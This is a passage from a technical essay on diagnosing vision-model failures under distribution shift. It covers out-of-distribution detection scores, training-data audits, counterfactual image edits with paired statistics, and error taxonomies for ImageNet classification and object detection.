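Here cos is the cosine similarity between the image and a name. If a fish has a similarity of 0.30 to "electric ray" and 0.33 to "Denison barb", and all other names have much lower similarities, the term for "Denison barb" is about 20 times the term for "electric ray", and the score is 0.05. Without "Denison barb" on the list, the score would be near 1.

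Rozumnyi and colleagues tried several lists of other names with eight models:

| Other names | Average FPR@95 | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| None (best score based on familiar names) | 77.8% | 71.8% |
| 5,000 dictionary words unlike the familiar names | 74.6% | 68.9% |
| About 19,600 close relatives, written by a language model | 58.6% | 51.3% |
| The 522 correct names | 13.8% | 6.0% |

This partly answers the criticism by Li, Lu and colleagues, which mainly concerned classifiers trained only on familiar classes. A model trained on captioned web images represents most of the differences needed here, even between close relatives, but using them requires the correct names, and supplying those amounts to knowing the answer in advance. Better vocabularies are worth pursuing, although recent gains elsewhere have been small. *Vision Also You Need* (2026), which uses a multimodal language model,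 lowered the false positive rate by 0.93 and 0.58 points in two ImageNet comparisons with an earlier method.

Detection also depends on the vision-language model's own training data. In *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) compared 84 CLIP models with 127 ImageNet models. They found that CLIP was competitive at OOD detection without further training, but its accuracy varied with the source of the training images.

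A second defence of OOD detectors does not rely on the claim that a low score identifies something new. The position paper *OOD Detectors Are Best Used Runtime Verifiers, Not Semantic Shift Classifiers* recommends using them to catch subtle changes that make a network less accurate on familiar kinds of image. In a case study on outlining polyps, this lowered the expected cost per patient by more than 40%. Guerin and colleagues go further in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, arguing that a monitor's value lies in the wrong predictions it discards, and that good OOD results can give a false impression of safety. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) notes that the same scores can also predict errors on familiar images. This defence is the more convincing case for using the scores in practice. But their sensitivity to familiar errors is a drawback for diagnosis, because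 if a score drops for every difficult image, an engineer cannot use it to tell which ones were difficult because they were new.

### Unknown objects in street scenes

An unfamiliar object, such as a camel, that covers 20,000 pixels takes up only 1% of a two-megapixel street image, so it may barely change a novelty score for the whole image. Scoring each pixel separately avoids this problem, but a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar pixels would wrongly flag about 100,000 of them per image. Many of these would probably lie along the edges of cars and people, where even a good model's class predictions are uncertain. A usable system therefore needs a threshold that flags far fewer familiar pixels, or a rule that ignores thin and scattered groups of flagged pixels.

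Classes also differ in how high their scores normally are. *Standardized Max Logits*, a 2021 method by Jung and colleagues for finding unexpected obstacles on roads, corrects for this by comparing each pixel's highest class score with the usual value for the predicted class:

(z_max − μ_c)/σ_c

where μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation of that score in training. If "road" pixels usually score 20 with a standard deviation of 2, and "rider" pixels 10 with a standard deviation of 3, a score of 12 is far too low for road but normal for a rider. The method still relies on the classifier's own outputs, so a camel with legs and a hump that the network treats as a typical rider would pass.

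If an object detector draws no box around an unfamiliar object, there is no prediction to score. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) reports that most out-of-distribution methods were designed for image classification and very few exist for object detection, and it names VOS as the pioneer. One way to avoid relying on a fixed list of classes is to use language. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes work by Greer and Trivedi that uses language-informed embeddings to monitor autonomous cars.

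When an out-of-distribution detector flags an image taken at night, it may be responding to the darkness rather than to an unfamiliar object. According to *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024), experiments have found that leading detectors respond more to covariate shift, such as a change in lighting, than to new classes. Yet the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes new classes as the field's main target, because people expect a classifier to cope with changed conditions.

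An engineer can test whether the object or the lighting explains a low score for a camel at midnight by comparing scores for a car at noon, a car at midnight and a camel at noon. If the car at midnight scores as low as the camel at noon, the low score for the camel at midnight is poor evidence that the animal was the problem. Even a clear result describes only the model's response and doesn't establish that the object was absent from training. Street photographs contain many objects without a class of their own, such as trailers in Cityscapes, which fall outside the 19 classes, so a network can be trained on images of an object without ever receiving a label for it.

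### Checking what training contained

Searching the training data avoids these ambiguities if the data are available. For Cityscapes, the published description is enough to rule out night images. But developers often train a network on a larger collection before training it on street scenes, and that collection may include night photographs without the street labels, so the search has to cover every stage of training.

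Even researchers who know their training data can wrongly believe that a class was absent from it. While testing a detector for unfamiliar classes on a document benchmark, Balachandran obtained an AUROC of 0.326, much worse than guessing. The supposedly unfamiliar class, memos, had been in the training set, so the detector correctly treated it as familiar. After Balachandran retrained the model without memos, the same detector reached 0.911.

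Datasets collected from the web are often so large that it is hard to establish that a condition was absent from them. ImageNet-C, for many years the standard test of robustness to unseen conditions, adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage to ImageNet validation photographs. It was a reasonable test for networks trained on ImageNet's mostly clean photographs, but it is less suitable for networks trained on LAION, a family of datasets with hundreds of millions or billions of captioned web pictures. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION for ImageNet-C's conditions and easily found blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. The web also contains many sketches, paintings and clip art, so drawings are no longer an unseen style either. A model that does well on drawings may have learned to cope with new conditions, or may just have trained on similar pictures.

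### Distortions that are rare on the web

Li, Klein and colleagues made six distortions so artificial that they should be rare even on the web. They applied each at five strengths to photographs of 16 broad kinds of object, such as birds, boats and chairs, which gave over 130,000 images. They also took a large network trained on two billion LAION images and trained it further on 336,000 photographs with the same distortions.

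| Distortion | What it does | Accuracy before extra training | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luminance checkerboard | makes alternate squares lighter or darker | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Glitched | shifts strips of the image and its colours | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Geometric shapes | covers the image with overlapping shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Vertical lines | redraws the image as bent line segments | 51.2% | 93.6% |
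| Mosaic | replaces small tiles with other pictures of similar colour | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Stickers | pastes patches of other images on top | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| None | | 99.8% | 99.2% |

The team ran the extra training to check that the distorted images could still be classified, but the results also help separate unfamiliarity from lost information. With vertical lines, the network was wrong on nearly half the images before the extra training and only 6% after it, so most of its failures came from lack of training on such images. With stickers, it was still wrong on a third of the images after extensive training, perhaps because the patches hid too much of the object. The checkerboard was supposed to be just as unfamiliar, yet the network classified those images fairly well from the start. These accuracies overstate what ordinary training would achieve for recognition in general, as the team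 suspects that the retrained network relied on cues people would not use.

The evidence that the distortions really are unfamiliar is reasonable but indirect. One argument is that models trained on web images find LAION-C much harder than ImageNet-C. Anyone asking whether novelty causes failure can't rely on this, because it infers the novelty from the failure. The other compares embeddings from a CLIP network using the Fréchet inception distance (FID). For two sets of images with mean embeddings m₁ and m₂ and covariances C₁ and C₂,

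FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The distance to LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. Both benchmarks start from ImageNet photographs, so the difference between the two distances is more informative than either number alone. But FID compares whole collections. LAION could contain thousands of photographic mosaics without much effect on its average embedding.

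Li, Klein and colleagues tested 58 vision models and 19 students, who classified a total of 11,400 images in a dark laboratory. Each student saw an image for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to choose one of 16 kinds of object. The team compared the best student with the best model at each strength of each distortion. The best model did far better on stickers, geometric shapes and the checkerboard. The two scored similarly on the other three distortions, though people beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. A few years earlier, people had easily outperformed models on distorted images.

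The comparison favours models slightly, since the best of 58 has more chances to excel than the best of 19, and people might have done better with more time. It is still strong evidence that modern models can cope with conditions they have rarely or never met. They do so in their own way. The team measured how far models and people made mistakes on the same images with

κ = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp)

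where c_obs is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected by chance. If both are right 80% of the time, chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and an observed agreement of 0.80 gives a κ of 0.375. The measured values ranged from 0 to 0.4. An engineer therefore can't safely predict which distorted images a model will fail on by asking which ones look difficult.

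### Removing a style from training

A more direct test of whether absence matters is to remove a condition from the training data, retrain the model and measure the drop in performance. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, had already shown that CLIP's robustness comes mainly from its diverse training images. Models trained on the same images were no more robust with captions than with class labels. This left open whether a model trained on diverse images learns to handle new styles, or whether those images simply include the styles used in the tests.

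In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) separated natural images from renditions (drawings, paintings and graphics with simplified textures). They removed near-duplicates from a set of LAION images, which left about 200 million, and labelled 19,000 of these as natural, rendition or ambiguous. They then trained classifiers to sort the rest, with thresholds strict enough that about 98% of the images assigned to a style in validation belonged to it. This produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million.

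They trained CLIP from scratch on LAION-Natural and on other sets of the same size, and tested each model on collections from which they had removed images of the wrong style:

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

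Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on natural images hardly changed. A generally worse model would have lost accuracy on both. The experiment changed the training images but kept their number and the training method the same, so it is much better evidence that the absence of renditions caused the failures than a low OOD score could be. The relative loss was similar for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, which suggests that collecting more photographs would not restore the lost accuracy.

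The model still scored 17.8% on tests with hundreds of possible classes, where guessing would be right less than 1% of the time, so it had learned something from photographs that carried over to drawings. Models trained on more natural images also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. A team whose street model fails at night may therefore need only a modest number of night images, though the proportions may not be the same for darkness.

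LAION-Natural may also contain some drawings. If the classifier's 98% precision held for the whole set, over a million of its images would not be clearly natural, though many of these could be ambiguous collages rather than drawings. Any remaining drawings would presumably make the measured performance loss smaller than it would be if drawings were completely absent.

### What "unseen" means for web-scale models

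An earlier study by some of the same researchers had removed LAION images that closely resembled those in the standard test sets, and CLIP still did well on drawings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of the remaining images, more than 10 million, were renditions. Removing close matches to the test drawings had therefore left many images in the same style, so the earlier result doesn't show that CLIP can recognise drawings without having seen any.

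Whether a camel on a road at night counts as unseen depends on the level of description. A web collection will probably contain thousands of camels and millions of roads at night, but few or no camels on roads at night, and certainly not this camel on this road. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) finds no consensus on which differences should count, with examples such as a sketch of a familiar animal or a new breed of it. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) compares the problem to the sorites paradox, the puzzle of how many grains make a heap. Some benchmark images classed as out-of-distribution are very close to training images despite having different labels, so the paper sorts test images by their degree of shift instead.

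For diagnosis, it seems best to describe the condition as broadly or narrowly as the suspected cause, and to report how many training images fit that description. If the suspected cause is darkness, the count should include all images of streets at night, whatever else is in them. If the model handles both camels by day and cars at night, the combination of camels and darkness is a better candidate, and the count should include only images of camels at night. A model can fail on a combination even after seeing many examples of each part, as with the ducks on grass earlier.

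A search can find no examples of a condition even when the training set contains thousands. If none of 19,000 randomly chosen LAION images showed a camel on a night road, the true share could still be as high as about 3 in 19,000 at 95% confidence, or about 32,000 images in a collection of 200 million. Searching all the images by their similarity to a sentence would reduce this uncertainty, but would miss any that the embedding represents badly. "Rare" is therefore usually a safer description than "absent" for a model trained on web images, unless the developers deliberately filtered the condition out.

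When the training data are secret, outsiders can't make even this estimate. GPT-4o's accuracy was 93% on the familiar images in *OODBench* (2026) and 58% and 42% on its two out-of-distribution sets. Because OpenAI has not released the model's training data, the low scores cannot establish that those images were unlike anything in it. An artificial distortion is more likely to be absent from training while it is new. Li, Klein and colleagues ask developers not to train on LAION-C except for analysis, but outsiders cannot check whether companies comply. An object that did not exist when a model's training data were collected cannot be in them, though it may closely resemble objects that are, as a new car may resemble last year's.

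Outsiders can also train an open model with and without the condition, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did. If the open model fails in the same way as the closed model only when the condition is missing from its training data, absence is a plausible explanation for the closed model's failure. However, the closed model may have been trained on the condition and failed for another reason. The most direct evidence would be the developer's own count of matching training images, which NHTSA requested from Tesla for fog and glare. Without that count, an engineer can report that the model fails in fog but can't establish that the absence of fog from training caused the failure.

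## Testing a suspected cause by changing the image

Darkness may not be the reason a model fails at night, even if its training data had no night images. The night images it fails on may also show busier streets or come from another camera. Comparing images that are otherwise alike, as with light and blur earlier, only removes differences that somebody recorded. An engineer can learn more by changing one condition in an image, keeping the scene the same, and running the same model on both versions. Researchers call the changed version a counterfactual image.

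Correct answers on ordinary images are just as hard to interpret. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) point out in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* that a model can correctly report a lesion because the question names it or because that kind of lesion often appears with the anatomy shown. Erasing the lesion from the image tests whether the answer depended on it.

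### Counting the answers that flip

Suppose an engineer edits 200 daytime street images to look as if they were taken at night. The model got 170 right by day and gets 136 right after the edit:

| | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right by day | 130 | 40 | 170 |
| Wrong by day | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| All | 136 | 64 | 200 |

The quantity to estimate is the average change in correctness across the pairs. If L answers flip from right to wrong and G from wrong to right, it is

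Δ = (G − L)/n

Here Δ is (6 − 40)/200, a loss of 17 percentage points. In the earlier example, real night images scored 25 points below daytime ones. The remaining 8 points may come from differences in what the night images show, or from the edit being milder than real darkness.

An approximate 95% confidence interval is

Δ ± 1.96 √(G + L − (G − L)²/n) / n

which gives a loss of 11 to 23 points. Two unrelated sets of 200 images with the same accuracies would give 9 to 25. Matching narrows the interval because a difficult street is usually difficult in both versions.

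The exact McNemar test uses only the flips. If the edit made no difference on average, each of the 46 flips would be equally likely to go either way, and a split as uneven as 40 to 6 would occur less than once in a million tries. *MissingBench-Verified* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses this test to compare a model's answers to the same questions under two conditions.

The table also provides evidence about restoration, the claim that a particular answer would have been right without the condition. Of the 64 edited images the model gets wrong, it gets 40 right in their daytime versions and 24 wrong in both versions. If a model samples its answers, however, a change from wrong to right on a single image may be due to chance. When Luo and colleagues asked nine vision-language models the same questions twice, each model's two verdicts agreed on only 77% to 95% of the edited images, although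 no model's overall score changed by more than 4 points. An engineer interested in one image should therefore run the model on both versions several times.

To explain failures on real night images, we would have to edit them to look like day. That is harder because the editor must generate details that the darkness hid, and it could turn a pedestrian into a shadow.

The 17 points measure the effect of darkness on this model. They don't show that a lack of night images in training caused that effect. Showing that would require changing the training set, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did with drawings.

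### Rendering the same object in different scenes

Before image generators were good enough, computer graphics was the most controlled way to make such pairs. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) takes 3D models of objects and surroundings, along with a list of properties to vary, such as pose, background, zoom and texture. It renders many combinations, runs the vision model on each and reports where the model fails. Because it builds every scene from known settings, it can change one setting and leave the rest exactly as they were.

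The team examined ResNet-18, an ImageNet classifier, on 16 kinds of object. Giving objects the skin of an animal, such as a zebra or crocodile, lowered accuracy by 90–95% on images the classifier had previously got right. It was also less accurate on coffee mugs when their insides were visible. Mugs in ImageNet usually contain coffee, so the researchers suspected that the classifier relied on the coffee. To test this, they rendered mugs holding different mixtures of water, milk and coffee. With the viewpoint fixed, the prediction stayed the same across all mixtures only 20.7% of the time. The classifier was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee, and adding water made "bucket" more likely.

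Across 408 backgrounds, the classifier recognised the mug best against skies, fields and mountains, even though mugs are rare there, and worst indoors and in cities. Accuracy fell as the number of edges in the background rose, so clutter seems a better explanation than unfamiliarity. But the researchers didn't vary clutter separately, and cluttered backgrounds differ from plain ones in other ways.

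To check whether these failures also occur outside computer graphics, they modelled a real studio room and chose ten rendered scenes for each of several objects, five that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong. They then rebuilt each scene in the room and photographed it. The classifier's result on the photograph matched its result on the simulation 85% of the time. Because half the scenes were chosen as failures, a simulation unrelated to reality would match about 50% of the time, so this is good evidence, though it covers only one room and one classifier. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as hammers, whose reflections are hard to model.

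### Generating a class under a named change

Rendering requires a 3D model of every object. Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset Interfaces*, replaced the renderer with Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. An obvious approach is to ask for "a photo of a plate in the grass", but the generator's idea of a plate may differ from the plates in the dataset. The team therefore taught it a new word for each ImageNet class:

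1. Keep the generator's weights fixed and add a word whose embedding can change.
2. Adjust that embedding until prompts containing the word lead the generator to reproduce the class's training images as well as possible.
3. Put the word in a prompt that names the change, such as "a photo of a [new word] at night".
4. Discard images whose CLIP similarity to the class name or to the change is too low. For "at night", 61% of images passed.

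Crowd workers then marked the images in each grid that showed the right object or the right change. They found both more often in the generated images than in Bing search results. Images retrieved from LAION showed the right change about as often, but more often lacked the object.

The results for plates show why the learned words matter. In images generated with the ordinary prompt, an ImageNet classifier recognised only 2% of plates in the grass. With the learned word, it recognised 75% of plates in the grass and 90% when the prompt named no change. The ordinary prompt produced almost only empty plates, while plates in ImageNet usually hold food. When Vendrow and colleagues used the learned word to generate empty plates, accuracy was 6%, so the missing food caused most of the drop. To confirm this, they photographed a real plate with and without food, on a table and in grass.

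Researchers generated images for 23 changes and tested many classifiers on them. Classifiers that were more accurate on ordinary images also tended to do better when the background changed, but this relationship was weaker when the lighting changed. Switching to a generally stronger model may therefore not help much with failures at night.

Each prompt produces a new scene, so these comparisons are between groups of images rather than matched pairs. They can estimate an average effect but cannot show which answers changed. The CLIP filter may also make the changes look less harmful than they are, because it discards objects that CLIP recognises poorly.

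### Editing real photographs

Newer tests mostly start from a real photograph and change part of it. *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a system called *Gen4Seg*, in which a language model rewrites the photograph's caption and a diffusion model edits the picture to match. The shapes stay in place, so the original pixel labels still apply. The table gives the average mean IoU of 13 segmentation models on the Pascal VOC photographs.

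| Version of the photographs | Mean IoU | Change from regenerated version |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.4 | |
| Regenerated without a change | 83.2 | |
| Object's colour | 80.5 | −2.7 |
| Weather | 79.6 | −3.6 |
| Style of the picture | 76.2 | −7.0 |
| Object's material | 60.0 | −23.2 |

Changing the material was by far the most harmful change, which is consistent with the animal-skin results in 3DB. Some of the drop in performance may be debatable, since a horse made of stone is arguably a statue but is still labeled "horse".

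Other tests remove something from the image. Luo and colleagues edited 175 photographs to make 452 images, each missing one essential part of an object, such as a bicycle's handlebar. Nine vision-language models correctly reported that the part was visible in the original photographs 94–100% of the time, but reported it missing in only 40–70% of the edited images. Gurram and colleagues erased lesions from 219 medical images, and nine commercial models still reported the lesion in 41–62% of them. When given a blank grey image instead, no model reported a lesion, so the question alone was not enough to produce the answer.

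### Edits that change too much or too little

An image-editing tool may change more than the engineer asked for. In an example from *Causal-Adapter* (2025), an edit meant to make a man look old also gave him glasses, although a differently worded prompt did not. In Yin and colleagues' images, changing an object's material to wood could also turn it brown. Recolouring objects lowered the score by only 2.7 points, so unintended colour changes probably explain little of the 23-point drop from changing the material.

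For a local edit, a mask around the object is usually used to protect the rest of the image. Yin and colleagues repeatedly restore the original content outside the mask while the generator runs. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes a check that compares the images before and after the edit and uses detection and segmentation to verify that the changes are concentrated within the target object. Neither method helps much when the edit changes day to night, because that should change nearly every pixel.

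Human review can catch editing problems that a mask misses. Luo and colleagues had three annotators answer the same question as the models without knowing which images were edited, and sent 21 items back for re-editing at least once. The annotators' answers were 98% correct on the final edited images, so unclear pictures are unlikely to explain the models' errors.

Such checks can also catch edits that change too little. In Gurram and colleagues' study, two medical specialists, likewise not told which images were edited, still saw the lesion in 16 of 36 images edited to erase it. Some of the models' apparent errors may have been correct readings. On the 20 erasures that the specialists accepted, the models still reported the lesion 43% of the time, with an interval of 32% to 56%. The basic finding still holds, but it rests on few images, and more radiologists were still reading them.

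### Traces left by the editor

A generated image differs from a photograph even when it shows the same thing, so the test can introduce its own distribution shift. *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) shows a generated night scene with green noise in the sky. Rendered images have the same problem. In 3DB, the classifier recognised only 17.5% of rendered views of a bowl on a plain white background, compared with 84% of bowls in ImageNet photographs.

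Passing the unchanged image through the same generator gives a fairer baseline. The models lost 1.2 points on Yin and colleagues' regenerated photographs, far less than they lost when the material was changed. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used Gemini to generate or regenerate their ordinary images as well as to edit the unusual ones, such as a three-legged peacock.

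In the street example, suppose the engineer regenerates the 200 daytime images without changing the light. Ten answers change from right to wrong and four from wrong to right, leaving 164 correct. The engineer should then compare the night versions with these regenerated images instead of the photographs, which reduces the loss from 34 answers to 28, or 14 percentage points. This control misses traces that appear only in the changed version, such as green noise that the generator adds only to night skies.

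Gurram and colleagues' control for a local edit is to fill an area of the same shape elsewhere in the image, leaving the lesion untouched. A model "denies" the lesion if it says the lesion is absent or declines to decide, and the measure is

gap = P(denied | lesion erased) − P(denied | control edit)

A model that reports 60% of erased lesions and 12% of intact ones as absent has a gap of 0.48. A model that outputs "absent" whenever it detects editing has a gap of zero. The commercial models' gaps ranged from 0.27 to 0.47.

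Even this control did not guarantee that results would carry over to unedited images. A small model that the team trained on edited images reached a gap of 0.76. On 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames, each pair from one patient and with a polyp in only one frame, its gap was only 0.24, the same as before that training. A version also trained on unedited images reached 0.61 on pairs from a hospital not used in training. It is therefore worth testing models on unedited pairs, especially models trained on edited images.

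Filtering out bad edits can also hide real failures. Yin and colleagues ignore pixels where a separate segmentation model's loss is more than twice or less than half the usual loss for that class. This removes visible artefacts, but it can also remove failures that the separate model shares with those under test, so the real effect of an edit may be larger than the score indicates.

### Conditions the generator cannot draw

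An image generator also learns from a finite set of pictures, and it may draw badly the same rare conditions on which the vision model fails. If an engineer asks for a camel on a road at night and gets an evenly lit camel under a dark sky, the vision model's correct answer is weak evidence that it would recognize a camel in real darkness.

Wang, Wu and colleagues kept an edited image only if two annotators, who didn't know what it was supposed to show, both chose the intended answer and found the image good enough. They accepted 510 of 936:

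| What the edit changed | Accepted |
|---|---|
| Shape of a traffic sign | 90% |
| Colour of an animal | 89% |
| Direction an object faces | 51% |
| Position of one object relative to another | 38% |
| Number of an animal's legs | 36% |

The researchers consider this consistent with generators favouring familiar arrangements, though some rejections were for ambiguity or poor image quality. Rejecting bad edits makes the test fairer but limits it to cases the generator could draw.

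Realistic night images are also difficult to generate. Yin and colleagues judged their night edits less realistic than those of an older method, and suspect that diffusion models struggle to manipulate brightness and light. Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation*, found that hand-written prompts produced very poor night images for testing. They instead tuned a generator on real day and night images from the same dataset, though the day and night images didn't have to show the same scenes. They then checked whether the generated night images lay close to real ones in a vision model's embedding space. Test sets with the added images were better at distinguishing models trained on night images from models that weren't. This method requires some real night images, but the engineer can reuse the daytime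 labels, and each generated night image has a daytime counterpart.

Researchers can also match real photographs, though this is more expensive. For *DarkDriving* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an automated car followed the same paths by day and by night on a closed test field, past cars that stayed parked in the same places. The team matched frames by the car's position and discarded pairs in which other objects had moved, leaving 9,538 pairs aligned to within centimetres. Running a detector on both halves of each pair would test the effect of night without a generator. However, the pairs come from a single test field, and because only cars are labelled, they cannot be used to measure how often darkness makes a model miss a pedestrian.

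## Other types of error in classification, detection and segmentation

In the paired example, the model got 30 of the 200 daytime street images wrong before anyone edited them. Darkness cannot explain those errors, and if the 200 images came from the same source as the training set, neither can any other shift. The same kinds of error will also turn up at night. To learn what darkness added, an engineer has to sort the errors by kind, in the same way, on familiar images and on target images. A kind that is equally common in both probably doesn't come from the shift. (Someone can also cause errors on purpose with an adversarial example, an image with small changes calculated to mislead a model, but none of the errors below needs an attacker.)

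### Sorting a classifier's errors on ImageNet

ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, each with one label from a list of 1,000. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, wrote a program that tries to explain each wrong answer. It goes through these explanations from the least to the most severe and stops at the first that fits:

1. **Overlapping classes.** The predicted class means the same as the labelled class or includes it. The program accepts "tusker" for an African elephant, since a tusker is any animal with tusks. It doesn't accept "African elephant" for a tusker, which might be a boar.
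2. **Missing labels.** The predicted object is in the image, but the label names another one. An image labelled "ox" may also show a barn and a fence.
3. **Similar classes.** The prediction and a correct class belong to the same group of classes that an untrained person could confuse, such as cornets and French horns. The researchers defined 161 groups by hand.
4. **Similar to something off the list.** One image labelled "coral reef" shows a butterflyfish that has no ImageNet class, and the classifier answered "rock beauty", a similar fish. The program looks up the ten most similar training images and checks whether any belongs to the predicted group. If so, CLIP chooses among names on and off ImageNet's list, and the explanation holds if it prefers one that is off the list.
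5. **Unusual examples.** A panel of experts had already marked the image as an untypical member of its class.
6. **Spurious correlation.** The predicted class is absent but often appears together with one that is present. For example, a ski mask may lead a model to answer "ski". The program uses a list of 1,019 such pairs.

Errors that fit none of these categories count as severe model failures. Overlapping classes and missing labels are labeling faults, so the program removes them before calculating a model's "multi-label accuracy".

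Across 962 models, severe failures made up a smaller share of the remaining errors in more accurate models. For manufactured objects, this share fell about three times as steeply once multi-label accuracy passed 93%. Confusion of similar classes accounted for up to 88% of a model's remaining errors on animals and other organisms, and up to 50% on manufactured objects. In the best models, spurious correlations accounted for up to 15% of the errors on manufactured objects.

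The program's counts are more reliable for some categories than for others. Experts had assigned 378 errors of one large model to categories 3 to 6. The program did not categorize 62 of them, and its category matched the experts' for 231 of the other 316, or 73%. But 192 of those matches were among the 242 errors that the experts had attributed to similar classes. The program matched the experts on only seven of the 52 errors they had attributed to spurious correlation.

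The categories also describe how far an answer is from the correct one, not what caused the error. If a model confuses two similar dog breeds because the photograph is dark, the program still counts the error as a confusion between similar classes. An object that isn't on the list of classes isn't necessarily unseen either, since it may have appeared in training without a label of its own, like the trailers in Cityscapes.

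### Wrong and incomplete labels

The 2023 program relied on older corrections to ImageNet's labels. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the whole validation set from scratch, drawing a box around each object that people notice at first sight. They found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, including those of the 3.8% of images that show nothing from the 1,000 classes. A third of the images show objects from more than one class.

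The table leaves out the images with no valid class. Its last column is calculated from the accuracies Volkov and colleagues published for each group of images.

| Model | Error rate, original labels | Error rate, new labels | Share of remaining errors on images whose original label was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 22.4% | 22% |
| SigLIP2-g | 13.3% | 11.0% | 47% |
| EVA-02 | 8.7% | 8.6% | 66% |

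Nearly a fifth of GPT-5.4's measured errors disappear with the new labels, partly because the scoring accepts any correct label when an image has several. EVA-02 hardly improves with the same corrections. It learned from ImageNet's training labels, and the published figures imply that it gave the original, wrong answer on at least a third of the 4,150 mislabelled images that show an ImageNet object. The old labels counted those answers as correct. So a model can appear accurate partly because it has learned a dataset's mistakes, and lose that advantage on a target set with different labels, even if the images look the same.

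Most people would mislabel some of these images too. One snake, originally labelled "Saharan horned viper", is a sidewinder, and only an expert would see much difference between the two species. The annotators identified it by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) relabelled 625 of the classes but left out most wildlife because earlier work had found it so hard to label. Even careful corrections differ. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared the new labels with a 2020 relabelling and found that they agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images.

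Wrong labels are especially common among the images that models fail on. Guo ran 66 classifiers on the validation set. A single ResNet-50 got a quarter of the images wrong, and 28% of those had a wrong label. All 66 classifiers got the same 1,892 images wrong. Of those that the annotators could decide, 61% had a wrong label, 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, and only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object.

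An engineer who looks for unseen conditions among the images that every model fails on may therefore find mostly wrong labels. The usual remedy is to have someone relabel those images without seeing the old label or the model's answer. Human checks seem to help. The photographs in ImageNet-A were chosen because a ResNet-50 failed on them, but people then selected the clear images of single objects. Guo estimates that 10% of its labels are wrong, about the same as in ImageNet.

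Wrong labels can also distort measurements of shift. Volkov and colleagues found that when GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g agree on an image, their answer contradicts the new label 4.7% of the time for ImageNet photographs and the existing label 13.4% of the time for ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings used to test robustness. They attribute the difference to at least 2,861 wrong labels among the drawings. If they are right, some of the accuracy that models appear to lose on drawings is due to label errors. This assumes that agreement between the two models is as reliable on drawings as on photographs, but the models may make the same mistakes on drawings because drawings are unfamiliar to both. Relabelling a random sample would show how much of the difference comes from wrong labels and how much from shared mistakes.

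### Six kinds of detection error

Detectors can fail in more ways than classifiers. Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, defined six categories that researchers still use:

| Category | What went wrong | How TIDE repairs it |
|---|---|---|
| Class | The box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with an object of another class | Corrects the class |
| Location | The class is right, but the IoU is between 0.1 and 0.5 | Moves the box onto the object |
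| Both | The IoU is between 0.1 and 0.5 with an object of another class | Deletes the box |
| Duplicate | The box is good, but a higher-scoring box already matches the object | Deletes the box |
| Background | The box has an IoU of at most 0.1 with every object | Deletes the box |
| Missed | The detector did not find the object, and no class or location error accounts for it | Removes the object from the count |

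TIDE measures the effect of each type of error by correcting all errors of that type and seeing how much the detector's average precision (AP) rises. To calculate AP for a class, one ranks the boxes by confidence and goes down the list, computing precision and recall at each box. Precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects found so far. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, after replacing each precision value with the highest precision at that recall or above. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all classes.

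Suppose a set of images contains five cars and a detector draws five boxes. Ranked by confidence, the first, third and fifth boxes are correct, the second is around a shadow, and the fourth covers too little of a car (IoU 0.4). The detector misses the remaining car completely.

| Repair | Precision at each car found | Cars counted | AP | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0.67, 0.60 | 5 | 45.3 | |
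| Background | 1, 1, 0.75 | 5 | 55.0 | 9.7 |
| Location | 1, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 5 | 68.0 | 22.7 |
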